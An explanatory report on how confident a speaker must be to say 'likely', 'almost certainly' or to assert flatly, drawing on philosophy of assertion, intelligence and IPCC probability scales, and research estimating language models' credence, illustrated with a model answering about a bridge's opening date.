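# How confident must a speaker be to say "likely", "almost certainly" or "it is so"? Credence thresholds and the sincerity of AI confidence words

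## Credence, confidence words and what sincerity asks

A credence threshold for a phrase is the lowest degree of confidence at which a speaker can use that phrase sincerely. The idea belongs to the philosophy of language and to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask what a person must believe, know or have evidence for before stating something as fact. The same question arises for "likely", "probably", "almost certainly" and other words for partial confidence. Computer scientists have recently taken it up for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which use these words when answering factual questions. They estimate how confident a model is and compare the estimate with the words in its answer.

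### Confidence and the words for it

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a *credence* and give it a number from 0 to 1. Credence 1 in a claim means complete confidence that it is true, 0 means complete confidence that it is false, and 0.5 means finding it as likely to be true as false. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, gives her own credences as about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. In the everyday sense of belief, a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or leaves the matter open. Jackson believes both of her claims but is surer of the sum, and only her credences show the difference. These exact numbers are idealised. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, pairs "probably" with 0.75 and "maybe" with 0.5, but warns that only the order of the words on the scale matters to his argument.

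The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) defines an assertion as a speech act (an act done by speaking, such as promising or warning) in which the speaker claims that something is true. A *confidence word*, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", shows how sure the speaker is. A *flat assertion* has no confidence word, as in "the bridge opened in 1928". Marsili, following the linguist Jennifer Coates, holds that confidence words also set how responsible the speaker is for the truth of the claim. A speaker who says that Plato will quit smoking tomorrow is responsible for that claim if Plato smokes the next day, but if she adds "perhaps", she has very little responsibility for it. Marsili counts the remark with "perhaps" as a supposition, which is too weak to be an assertion.

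### The Lockean thesis

A flat assertion doesn't state a credence, but the two are usually linked through belief. On the standard view, a person who asserts a claim expresses a belief in it, and many philosophers hold that belief goes with high credence. Richard Foley named this the *Lockean thesis*, after some remarks by John Locke. On one version, believing a claim is the same thing as having a credence in it above some threshold. On the other, which concerns rationality, a person rationally believes a claim exactly when their rational credence in it is high enough.

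The two forms of the thesis differ over a gambler who believes that his horse will win but gives it one chance in ten. If belief just is high credence, his state is impossible. If the thesis concerns rationality, his state is possible but irrational. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, calls the two forms constitutive and normative. Jackson reserves the name "Lockean thesis" for the normative form, and this report does the same from here on.

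A threshold can come out of a simple calculation. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, starts from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Let a true belief have value T, let a false belief have a negative value F, and let suspended judgment have value 0. A person with credence c in a claim then expects

c·T + (1 − c)·F

from believing it. Belief beats suspended judgment only when this sum is above zero, which happens when c is greater than −F / (T − F). If an error is three times as bad as a true belief is good (T = 1, F = −3), the threshold is 0.75. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

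In this calculation, the threshold is the same for every claim if T and F are. Dorst argues that T and F can differ between claims, and that the threshold then varies with the claim and the context. An example from Keefe also suggests that the threshold varies. She readily believes that the bank is open on Saturday, but holds back when a friend's life depends on it, although she has no new evidence and is arguably no less confident. Keefe adds that "belief" is vague, so even a threshold for one context may have no sharp value. Fair lotteries in which each ticket is almost sure to lose are a separate problem for any threshold below 1.

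All this concerns belief, and the step from belief to speech is also disputed. Dorst observes that someone who gives rain a 70% chance will readily say "I think it will rain", and that "the dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is" sounds wrong. He concludes that thinking something requires only finding it likely. But "I think it will rain" is weaker than "it will rain", so someone who accepts Dorst's account of "think" can still hold that a flat assertion expresses something more demanding than belief, such as knowledge.

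### Sincerity, warrant and calibration

A statement made with some degree of confidence can go wrong in several ways, and writers on AI often conflate them.

A speaker is *sincere* when what she says matches her state of mind, whether or not the claim is true. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, measures sincerity "against the mind, not against the world". J. L. Austin, the founder of speech-act theory, compared the insincerity of a lie to that of a promise the speaker does not intend to keep.

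*Warrant* is the standing that entitles a speaker to make an assertion. Philosophers disagree about what gives a speaker warrant. The current entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out rival rules, which require the claim to be known, true, justified, believed or certain.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. It applies only to a set of claims, not to a single statement. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker calls 70% likely are true.

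The encyclopedia entry describes a man who tells a friend that he has a cat at home, with no way of knowing that thieves have just broken in and taken it. His statement is sincere and he has excellent grounds for it, so it satisfies a rule that requires justification, but it is false and so breaks any rule that requires truth or knowledge. If he had denied having a cat at home, he would have been lying, even though his statement would have been true by accident.

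A speaker can also be sincere without warrant. Someone with only a hunch that the train will be late may fully believe it and say so. In experiments by Markus Kneer, which the entry reports, participants judged that a hunch is not good enough ground for an assertion. An assertion can have warrant without being sincere, as when a teacher who privately rejects a well-supported theory teaches it as true. Jennifer Lackey, who thinks an assertion needs only grounds that would make belief rational, counts such a "selfless" assertion as proper, even though it is insincere.

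Calibration requires a record of forecasts. Suppose it rains on sixty of a hundred days. A forecaster who has credence 0.9 in rain each day and says "90%" every time is sincere but badly calibrated. Her colleague is privately certain of rain every day, but his station's rules make him announce "60%". His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though none of them expresses his actual credence.

Most of the numbers in research on language models concern calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence score, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a training method called CalibSFT cut this error for one confidence measure from 17.62 to 9.67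 percentage points on questions like those in its training data, and from 30.53 to 18.19 on other kinds of questions. This improvement does not bear directly on sincerity, because the calculation compares scores with the right answers, not with any credence behind the scores.

### The test and the bridge

The requirement of sincerity on a phrase w, applied to a claim p, takes this form:

**w is sincere only if c(p) ≥ t(w)**

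Here c(p) is the speaker's credence in the claim p, and t(w) is the threshold for the phrase w. Flat assertion also counts as a phrase, although it contains no confidence word.

The test sets a minimum credence for each confidence word but no maximum. Marsili imagines a politician, George, with credence 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. George overstates his confidence by 0.25 if he says "certainly" and understates it by 0.25 if he says "perhaps". *Gradual Lies* (Jung 2026) proposes to define the degree of a lie as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. By the size of that difference alone, George's two statements would be equally bad. Marsili thinks that most people would judge "certainly" the worse of the two. A stronger word carries a stronger commitment, so breaking it is more serious, while understatement generally passes for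 prudence. The test follows Marsili in allowing understatement, so someone who is 99% sure and says "perhaps" will pass, even if she misleads her listener.

Failing the test is also a lesser fault than lying. If George said flatly, at credence 0.75, that Iraq has the weapons, then in Marsili's view he would misrepresent his degree of belief but would not be lying, because he still thinks the claim is probably true.

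The formula leaves open the value of t(w) for "likely" and especially for flat assertion. It also doesn't specify whether that value is constant or varies with the stakes and the question, or whose credence belongs on the left-hand side. For a human speaker, it is plainly her own. But a language model answers the same question for many people who word it differently, and its confidence may differ from one wording to the next.

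A threshold is the lowest credence at which a speaker uses a word, and it is hard to tell from a model's usage whether a threshold has moved. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares the internal confidence behind each confidence word in a model's answers across sets of questions. The values were fairly stable within one kind of task and less stable across tasks, although the words kept the same order of confidence. The variation across tasks does not prove that any threshold moved, because the typical credence behind "likely" will rise on an easier set of questions even if the threshold stays the same.

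To compare the positions, suppose a user asks a language model whether a certain bridge opened before 1930, and the model has credence 0.72 that it did. It may answer "it did", "it almost certainly did" or "it likely did". A credence of 0.72 is well above even odds, well short of certainty, and a little under the 0.75 that Marsili assigns to "probably", so a small difference in the threshold can change whether an answer counts as sincere. The actual opening date does not affect sincerity, so if the bridge opened in 1934, "it likely did" was wrong about the bridge but may still have been sincere.

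### Three ways to estimate a model's credence

Researchers cannot measure a model's credence directly, so they work with an *estimated credence* based on the model's repeated answers, its token probabilities or its stated numerical confidence.

In the repeated-answers method, a researcher asks a model the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) divides the count of the most frequent answer by the total number of answers. If 18 of 25 answers put the bridge before 1930, the estimate is 18/25, or 0.72. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) justifies the method on the grounds that a confident model should give stable answers. The method also works on commercial models whose internal probabilities researchers cannot access.

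Token probabilities come from inside the model, which writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities measures how strongly the model favours that particular string of words, though the same claim could be worded differently. For example, two tokens at 0.90 and 0.58 give about 0.72. A variant called P(True) gets closer to the claim itself. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes it by showing the model the question and its own answer, asking whether the answer is true or false, and taking the probability of the token for "true".

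The simplest method is to ask for a number. In the same paper, the researchers prompt for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain") and divide it by 100. The result is not quite a credence, because a credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, while a person who is completely unsure about a yes-or-no question has a credence near 0.5. A reply of "72" about the bridge therefore may not mean a credence of 0.72.

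Each method has many versions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27, of which 10 used token probabilities, 13 used consistency among answers and four used the model's own statements. The labels can also mislead, because papers give the same quantity different names. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), "verbalized confidence" is the average confidence the model stated in the runs that gave the majority answer. The paper on CalibSFT computes the same quantity and calls it "self-consistency".

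The methods also give different results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared them on 100 trivia questions with models from two families. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The number stated with the answer scored 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Agreement with three further answers scored only 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes repeated a mistake in all three. This happened for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

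With so few errors, the exact figures deserve little weight. They also rank the methods by how well they track the truth, not by how well they measure credence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may be confident and mistaken, in which case full agreement among its answers correctly reflects its confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) questions all three methods as measures of credence, and leaves open whether models have credences at all. It treats stated numbers as unreliable indicators, finds no mechanism that guarantees that a model's credence shows up in its repeated answers, and points out that token probabilities attach to pieces of text, while credences attach to claims.

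Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same fixed answers again, using equivalent wordings of the question. The stated number moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. A shift of 0.084 could put the model's credence about the bridge as low as 0.64 or as high as 0.80. If the threshold for "likely" were 0.7, "it likely did" could then be sincere under one wording of the question and insincere under another.

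## The view that each word has one fixed threshold

On this view, t(w) is a constant for each word. "Likely" requires the same credence of every speaker on every subject, so a published table can list the number. The view's best-known defenders are officials who report on uncertain events to readers who act on those reports. They propose it as a convention and don't claim that ordinary English already works this way.

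### The case for a public number

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a report that pools the judgment of several agencies, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff soon asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the planners had understood something much lower. He then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

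Each member may have been sincere by his own standard. But the members shared no threshold for "serious possibility", so the sentence committed the board as a whole to no particular odds, and the planners had nothing definite to rely on. With an agreed number, a writer can learn how confident she must be to use a word, and a reader can infer the odds from it.

An agreed number also lets other people check the record. Suppose an agency's scale defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, and its analysts call 200 events likely. If between 110 and 160 of the events happen, the record fits the scale. If 180 happen, the analysts have been too cautious with the word. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives a similar reason for precise language: clear meaning lets others assess whether a judgment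 was accurate. Counting outcomes this way tests whether the analysts are calibrated, but not whether they are sincere.

### The published scales

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. So they started again from the numbers and kept five grades.

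*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale for writers of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded in 2004 that intelligence reports express their uncertainties properly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The 2007 version of the American directive ICD 203 put that demand into effect.

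| Level | Kent, 1964 | IPCC, 2010 (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | ICD 203, 2015 (ODNI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to certain | almost certain: 87–99% | virtually certain: 99–100%; extremely likely: 95–100% | almost certain: 95–99% |
| Very probable | no separate term | very likely: 90–100% | very likely: 80–95% |
| Probable | probable, likely: 63–87% | likely: 66–100% | likely: 55–80% |
| Barely probable | no separate term | more likely than not: above 50%, to 100% | no separate term |
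| About even | chances about even: 40–60% | about as likely as not: 33–66% | roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Improbable | probably not, unlikely: 20–40% | unlikely: 0–33% | unlikely: 20–45% |
| Very improbable | no separate term | very unlikely: 0–10%; extremely unlikely: 0–5% | very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Close to impossible | almost certainly not: 2–12% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | almost no chance: 1–5% |

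All three scales allow "likely" from 66% to 80%, but they differ outside that range. A speaker with credence 0.57 may say "likely" under ICD 203 but not under the other two, and one with credence 0.90 may say "almost certain" on Kent's scale but not under ICD 203. Kent's scale also has gaps, because he gave each grade a midpoint and a margin. No grade on it covers a credence of 0.62 or 0.15.

American tax lawyers grade their formal opinions in a similar way, according to how well a client's position would stand up to a challenge. Slides from the Kenan Institute's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022) list the grades as "reasonable basis", "substantial authority", "more likely than not", "should" and "will". Only "more likely than not" has a well-sourced number. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the compilation of US government rules, explained it as a likelihood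 greater than 50%. According to *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*, a taxpayer can sometimes escape a penalty only by reasonably believing that the position is more likely than not to succeed. The taxpayer can base that belief on a professional's opinion if the opinion unambiguously puts the chance above 50%.

The table leaves out the other tax grades because they have an order but no settled values. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that "should" is not directly related to the tax code or the regulations. The law firm Wood LLP puts "should" at about 60% and "reasonable basis" at roughly one chance in three in *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, but it puts "reasonable basis" at 20% or 25% in *Seven Reasons*. A client who reads both articles can tell that "should" is stronger than "reasonable basis", but not what credence "reasonable basis" requires.

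### Floors and bands

The IPCC and ICD 203 differ on more than where "likely" begins. Mastrandrea and colleagues specify that an outcome called "likely" can have any probability from 66% to 100%, with fuzzy boundaries. That makes the number a floor, and it gives the test of sincerity the form it has had so far:

**"likely" is sincere only if c(p) ≥ 0.66**

ICD 203 gives the word a ceiling as well, which makes its range a band:

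**"likely" is sincere only if 0.55 ≤ c(p) ≤ 0.80**

A speaker with credence 0.97 who says "likely" passes the IPCC's test, since 0.97 is above 0.66. She fails the test of ICD 203, under which she should have said "almost certain". She also fails on Kent's scale for the same reason, since it too is made of bands.

The IPCC's floor rules out words that are too strong, but Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to choose the calibrated language that conveys the most information to the reader. At 0.97 that is "extremely likely", which starts at 95%. An author who writes "likely" at 0.97 breaks this second rule, though she claims nothing she doesn't believe. ICD 203 has only one rule, and understating breaks it just as overstating does.

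Whether "likely" should have a ceiling as well as a floor depends on what the reader may infer from it. Someone who knows ICD 203 and reads "likely" is entitled to conclude that the event has at least a 20% chance of not happening. If the analyst privately puts that chance at 3%, the reader may spend money preparing for a failure that the analyst hardly expects, and that misstatement is hard to excuse as modesty. A reader who knows that the IPCC's "likely" runs all the way to 100% can't draw the same conclusion, so the same understatement misleads her less. The drawback of having only a floor is that habitual understatement is harder to detect. If 98% of the outcomes that a group of authors called "likely" came true, the record would still fit the IPCC's range, so their use of the word alone wouldn't show that they were too timid.

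### What a number leaves out

Each of these scales combines a threshold for credence with a condition on evidence, which is closer to warrant than to sincerity. For a single event, Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve likelihood words for cases in which report authors also have "high" or "very high" confidence, meaning good evidence and broad agreement among experts, not a probability. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to admit ignorance. A person may have credence 0.5 because she has studied a fair coin or because she knows nothing about the matter, and the IPCC lets her use the phrase only in the first case. Kent kept the bare word "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate.

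The scales also give little guidance on flat assertion. Kent describes a briefing officer who reports on a reconnaissance flight and points to a new airfield on the map. All its aircraft are military, and its support buildings look like those of known military bases. Kent reckons that this evidence makes the case "90 percent of the way" but can't justify stating flatly that the airfield is military, so the officer rightly says "almost certainly". The IPCC holds that plain statements of fact may be appropriate where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. Neither source gives a minimum credence for plain statement, although Kent's chart has a line for 100% certainty above "almost certain".

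Kent's colleagues objected that his numbers gave language a false precision. He called these opponents "poets", and they argued that expressions such as "may well" convey nuances that a graded vocabulary loses. He thought their best point was that many readers are poets too, so they may not understand the number a writer had in mind when she picked her word from the chart. David Wark surveyed the use of such words at about the same time and, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other words. In a later note on the essay, the CIA concedes that Kent's efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

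A smaller difficulty arises when a writer combines confidence words. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, then "we believe it likely" should stand for 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Kent calls that multiplication ridiculous, because writers add "we believe" out of modesty and don't mean to change the odds. He lets "likely" alone set the probability. Anyone who applies a fixed scale to ordinary prose needs a rule like this, since confidence words seldom appear alone in a sentence.

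### The threshold a community should choose

Kent and the IPCC chose their numbers by judgment, but Olsson and Vallinder (2013) try to derive the right threshold for assertion. In *Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks*, they propose that an assertion rule is valid for a community to the extent that the community would get the best epistemic result if everybody followed it, and they ask which threshold would give that result.

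They measure the result with an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who values a person's state of belief by her credence in the true answer. If four people have credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true claim, the group's score is the average, 0.55. If they talk and end up at 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, the score rises to 0.75. The practice has raised the score by 0.20, even though the third person's credence in the truth fell.

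Olsson and Vallinder then ran computer simulations of communities trying to find out whether a single claim was true. In the main setting, they generated 1,000 networks of 2 to 20 people, with a 25% chance of a link between any two. People began with random credences, and their own inquiries gave the right answer about 60% of the time. At each step a person could inquire, speak to the people she was linked to, or do both. She asserted the claim only if her credence in it reached the threshold, and its negation only if her credence in the negation did. Listeners updated their credences by the rules of probability and revised how far they trusted each source.

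After 10 steps, the communities did best with a threshold of about 0.92. The best threshold rose with the number of steps, to about 0.99 at 100 steps, and approached 1 in the limit. Olsson and Vallinder say they have no clear-cut explanation, but they offer a hypothesis. A person's own inquiries put her in touch with the facts, while another person's word also reflects the credence that person happened to start with. When time is short, she needs other people's reports, so it helps if they speak before they are certain. A higher threshold is better when there is plenty of time, because she then hears fewer reports and relies more on her own inquiries. At the low thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, the communities did worse as the researchers added links.

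Olsson and Vallinder varied the other settings one at a time at 100 steps, and the best threshold mostly stayed near 0.99. When everyone started with credence 0.7 in the truth, a lower threshold did better, because most of what people would say was true anyway. A lower threshold also did better when inquiries misled more often than not, although communities then ended up further from the truth whatever the threshold. When people distrusted one another so much that they took a report as evidence against the claim, the best threshold was 1, which cut out the damaging messages.

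This gives the fixed view a principled way to choose a number, but the number is fixed only for a given community with a given amount of time. Olsson and Vallinder similarly think that philosophers who demand certainty for assertion are right about the limit of inquiry, and that those who don't are right about any finite inquiry. The figures of 0.92 and 0.99 also depend on the simulated people being able only to assert the claim, assert its negation or keep quiet. A person at 0.80 can't say "likely". If she could, she could share what she knows without a flat assertion, and the best threshold for flat assertion might be higher. The simulation therefore supports a high threshold for flat assertion but gives no evidence about the thresholds for confidence words.

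### The lottery and the preface

The best-known objections to a fixed threshold concern belief. They also apply to flat assertion because, on the standard view, a flat assertion expresses a belief. So if no fixed credence suffices for belief, none suffices for sincere flat assertion.

Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, illustrates Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox with a fair lottery that has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose the threshold for rational belief is 0.99. The argument then runs as follows.

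1. The chance that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so the rational credence that it will lose is 0.999.
2. That is above 0.99, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
3. The same holds for each of the other 999 tickets.
4. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe all of them together. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
5. But everyone knows that one ticket will win, so it is rational to believe that not every ticket will lose.

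Steps 4 and 5 imply that it is rational to believe both a claim and its negation, which seems impossible. Raising the threshold to any value below 1 doesn't help. With a threshold of 0.9999, a lottery with 10,000 tickets produces the same contradiction.

David Makinson's preface paradox is about an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. In Silva's version, a person with a good memory has 1,000 independent beliefs about what she did last year, each of them rational. By the rule in step 4, it is rational for her to believe that all 1,000 are true. Under the Lockean thesis, she should be highly confident of anything she rationally believes, so she should be highly confident that all 1,000 are true. Yet if her credence in each is 0.99, her credence that all are true should be about 0.00004.

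Silva uses the lottery against the idea that high credence is enough for rational belief, and the preface against the idea that rational belief requires high credence. The preface is harder to dismiss. Someone can decline to believe that ticket 1 will lose and say only that it almost certainly will. Withholding belief from every ordinary memory is a much greater sacrifice, because those memories are as well supported as most of what anyone believes.

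A long answer to a factual question has the same structure as the author's book. If a language model or a person makes ten independent claims, each at credence 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With twenty claims it is about 0.36, so the answer probably contains an error even though each claim is very probably true. The claims in a real answer are often connected, in which case the probability that ten claims at 0.95 are all true can lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

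This is less of a problem for confidence words than for flat assertions. Under ICD 203, each of the ten claims is "almost certain" and the answer as a whole is "likely", without conflict, because nobody supposes that a speaker who calls each claim almost certain must say the same of all ten together. The paradoxes arise because believing each claim seems to require believing them all together, whereas high credence doesn't carry over in this way. So they threaten a fixed threshold for "it is so" far more than one for "likely".

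### What the replies cost

Richard Foley and others reject the rule in step 4. On their view, it can be rational to believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.28, and it seems strange to require someone to believe something that is much more likely false than true. Dropping the rule blocks both paradoxes without changing the threshold.

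On this view, a person can't simply combine her beliefs as premises. If the threshold is 0.9 and she has credence 0.95 in each of several independent claims, she may believe two of them together, since their joint probability is just above 0.90, but not three, since theirs is about 0.86. She may also rationally hold a set of beliefs that she knows can't all be true, such as that each ticket in a lottery will lose and that one will win. Foley's defenders accept this as normal for someone who knows that she makes mistakes.

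Even without the rule for combining beliefs, a fixed threshold below 0.999 makes it rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose merely because it is unlikely to win. Many philosophers think such bare statistics don't justify belief, and it also sounds wrong to tell someone flatly "your ticket lost" before the draw is announced. Silva counts this problem of "merely statistical evidence" among the leading objections to the Lockean thesis.

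Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), keeps the rule and gives up the constant threshold. He proposes that a belief should be stable, meaning that learning something compatible with it would not lower its probability to one half or below. In the simplest version, a person lists the possibilities that matter to her question and gives each a probability. A group of possibilities is stable if each member is more probable than everything outside the group combined, or if everything outside it has zero probability. She picks a stable group and believes whatever is true in all of its members. The threshold for belief is then the probability of the group. Since all her beliefs are true throughout the same group, their conjunction is too, so she can believe it as well.

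In the lottery, each of the 1,000 possible winners has probability 0.001. If she leaves one of them out of the group, the omitted winner is as probable as each member, so the group is not stable. Only the group of all 1,000 is stable, and its probability is 1. Her threshold rises to 1, so she doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose.

But the outcome depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, the only possibilities are that it loses, with probability 0.999, and that it wins, with probability 0.001. "Ticket 1 will lose" is then stable by itself, and she may believe it. Likewise, if the model considers only whether the bridge opened "before 1930", at 0.72, or "1930 or later", at 0.28, it may believe the first. If it instead considers decades, with 0.24 each for the 1900s, 1910s and 1920s and 0.28 for the 1930s, the three early decades no longer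 form a stable group, because each is less probable than the 1930s. Only the full list is stable, so the model may no longer believe that the bridge opened before 1930, even though its credence in that is still 0.72.

The theory also gives odd results for long answers. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with probability 0.95, the probability that all are true is 0.60. That possibility is stable, so the speaker may believe the whole answer despite a 0.40 chance that it contains a mistake. The same holds for up to thirteen claims, where the probability that all are true is 0.51. At fourteen it drops to 0.49. If the speaker distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, no stable group then lets her believe any of the fourteen, including the thirteen she could believe before. Leitgeb's theory is a coherent account of belief, but it can't supply a constant threshold. Setting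 the threshold at 1 for everyone would make it constant, but would rule out belief in almost anything uncertain.

### The bridge on a fixed scale

The model has credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930. "It likely did" is sincere on all three published scales, because they all apply "likely" to credences between 0.66 and 0.80. "It almost certainly did" is insincere, because Kent requires at least 0.87 for it and ICD 203 requires 0.95, while the IPCC's nearest term, "virtually certain", requires 0.99. "It did" is also insincere if we accept Kent's judgment about the airfield or 0.92, the lowest of the best thresholds in Olsson and Vallinder's main simulations.

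These verdicts are clear as long as the credence stays at 0.72. If rewording the question moves it by 0.08 either way, the two stronger answers still fail, but "it likely did" no longer clearly passes. At 0.80, it is at the very top of the ICD 203 range. At 0.64, it still passes on Kent's scale and under ICD 203, but falls just below the IPCC's lower limit, which is deliberately imprecise.

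## The view that flat assertion needs knowledge or certainty

The published scales give numbers for "likely" and "almost certain" but none for plain statement, and many philosophers think no number could be the right standard for it. They hold that a speaker may say "it is so" only if she knows that it is so or, on a stricter version, only if it is certain. A speaker who doesn't meet this standard can still share what she thinks, but she needs to use a confidence word.

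### The knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson gave the view its best-known form in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, quotes his rule:

**One must: assert that p only if one knows that p.**

Williamson treats knowledge as the source of a speaker's authority to assert. Someone who asserts what she doesn't know is like someone who gives an order she has no authority to give. The order may be sensible, and people may follow it, but she still wasn't entitled to give it.

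Defenders of the rule usually cite three facts about ordinary talk, one of which concerns lotteries. Suppose a friend holds one of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, and the winning ticket has been drawn but not announced. To many philosophers it sounds wrong to tell her "your ticket lost", although the probability that it did is 0.999. With a million tickets the remark sounds no better, even at a credence of 0.999999. Once a newspaper prints the winning number, anyone who has read it may say "your ticket lost", even if the paper misprints a number more often than once in a million. Defenders of the rule say this is because the newspaper's reader knows that the ticket lost, while someone who has only the odds doesn't.

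The question "How do you know?" also supports the view that flat assertion needs knowledge. It is a natural reply to almost any flat assertion, even though the speaker hasn't mentioned knowing, and it presupposes that she does know. Benton ranks such challenges by aggressiveness. "How do you know?" questions the speaker's authority indirectly, "Do you know that?" questions it openly, and "You don't know that!" rejects it. He adds that people who can't answer a question usually say "I don't know", even when they were asked about a meeting time and not about their knowledge.

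The remaining support is the absurdity of "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". The sentence can be true, since it may be raining without the speaker knowing. Under the knowledge norm, though, nobody could be entitled to assert it, because a speaker would have to know both halves. If she knows the second half, then it is true, so she doesn't know the first.

### Weak belief and strong assertion

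Assertion could require knowledge or certainty even if belief requires much less. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in *Belief is Weak* (2016) that a person can believe a claim merely because she finds it likely, but needs much more to assert it. Mandelkern and Dorst's *Assertion is Weak* (2022) presents the earlier paper's evidence, then disputes the claim that assertion requires much more than belief.

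The evidence for weak belief comes from what people comfortably say about their own opinions. Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance it will be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. He can say "I think he'll bring Indian" without misleading anyone. "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win" sounds as wrong as Dorst's sentence about the dog, but it sounds fine if "know" replaces "think".

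Evidence that assertion requires more than belief comes from comparing claims with and without "I think". "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" is an ordinary remark, but "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" is absurd. Likewise, Liam can say that he thinks John will bring Indian food but isn't completely confident of it. He can't say that John will bring Indian food but he isn't completely confident of it. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre conclude that the evidence that entitles a person to believe something may not entitle her to assert it. The Liam example suggests that assertion requires nearly full confidence.

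If they are right, the Lockean thesis could be true, with a threshold not far above 0.5, and still leave open how confident a speaker must be to say "it is so". The paradox about believing that each lottery ticket will lose would also be a problem only for belief, not for assertion.

### Certainty by the standards of the moment

Vollet (2020), in *Certainty and Assertion*, argues that flat assertion requires certainty, not just knowledge. "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds as absurd as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge as "Do you know that?", and "I'm not sure" is as good a way of declining to answer as "I don't know". We would not expect this if a speaker needed only knowledge and could have it without certainty.

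Williamson answers that people are reluctant to apply different standards for knowledge and certainty, so a speaker who denies being certain seems to deny knowing as well. Vollet replies, following Jason Stanley, that people do apply different standards when they talk about someone else. It is fine, for example, to say that a woman knows the answer but isn't certain of it because she is cautious. So the reluctance isn't as general as Williamson's answer requires.

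Vollet's own norm allows a speaker to assert a claim only if it is *epistemically certain* for her, meaning that her evidence supports it strongly enough. He distinguishes this from *subjective certainty*, which is a high degree of confidence. A poker player who bets with complete confidence that her hand is the best has subjective certainty, but she lacks epistemic certainty if nothing she can see makes it certain that her hand is the best.

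Vollet argues that the standard for "certain", like the standard for "tall", depends on the conversation. This is a reply to the objection that a certainty requirement would let people assert almost nothing, because so little is certain. Sam, whose plane has just landed, can tell Mary over the phone that it is certain he's on the ground, because he can see it through the window. A student in a class on Descartes can say it isn't certain that there is a table in the room, because an evil demon might be deceiving everyone. Both have the evidence of their eyes, but the class applies a stricter standard. Speakers also seem aware that the standard shifts. If John says it is certain that Robert will arrive at ten, and then admits that he can't rule out an exceptional traffic jam, he can explain that he didn't mean it was *that* certain. A similar explanation would be baffling if he had said "I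 know".

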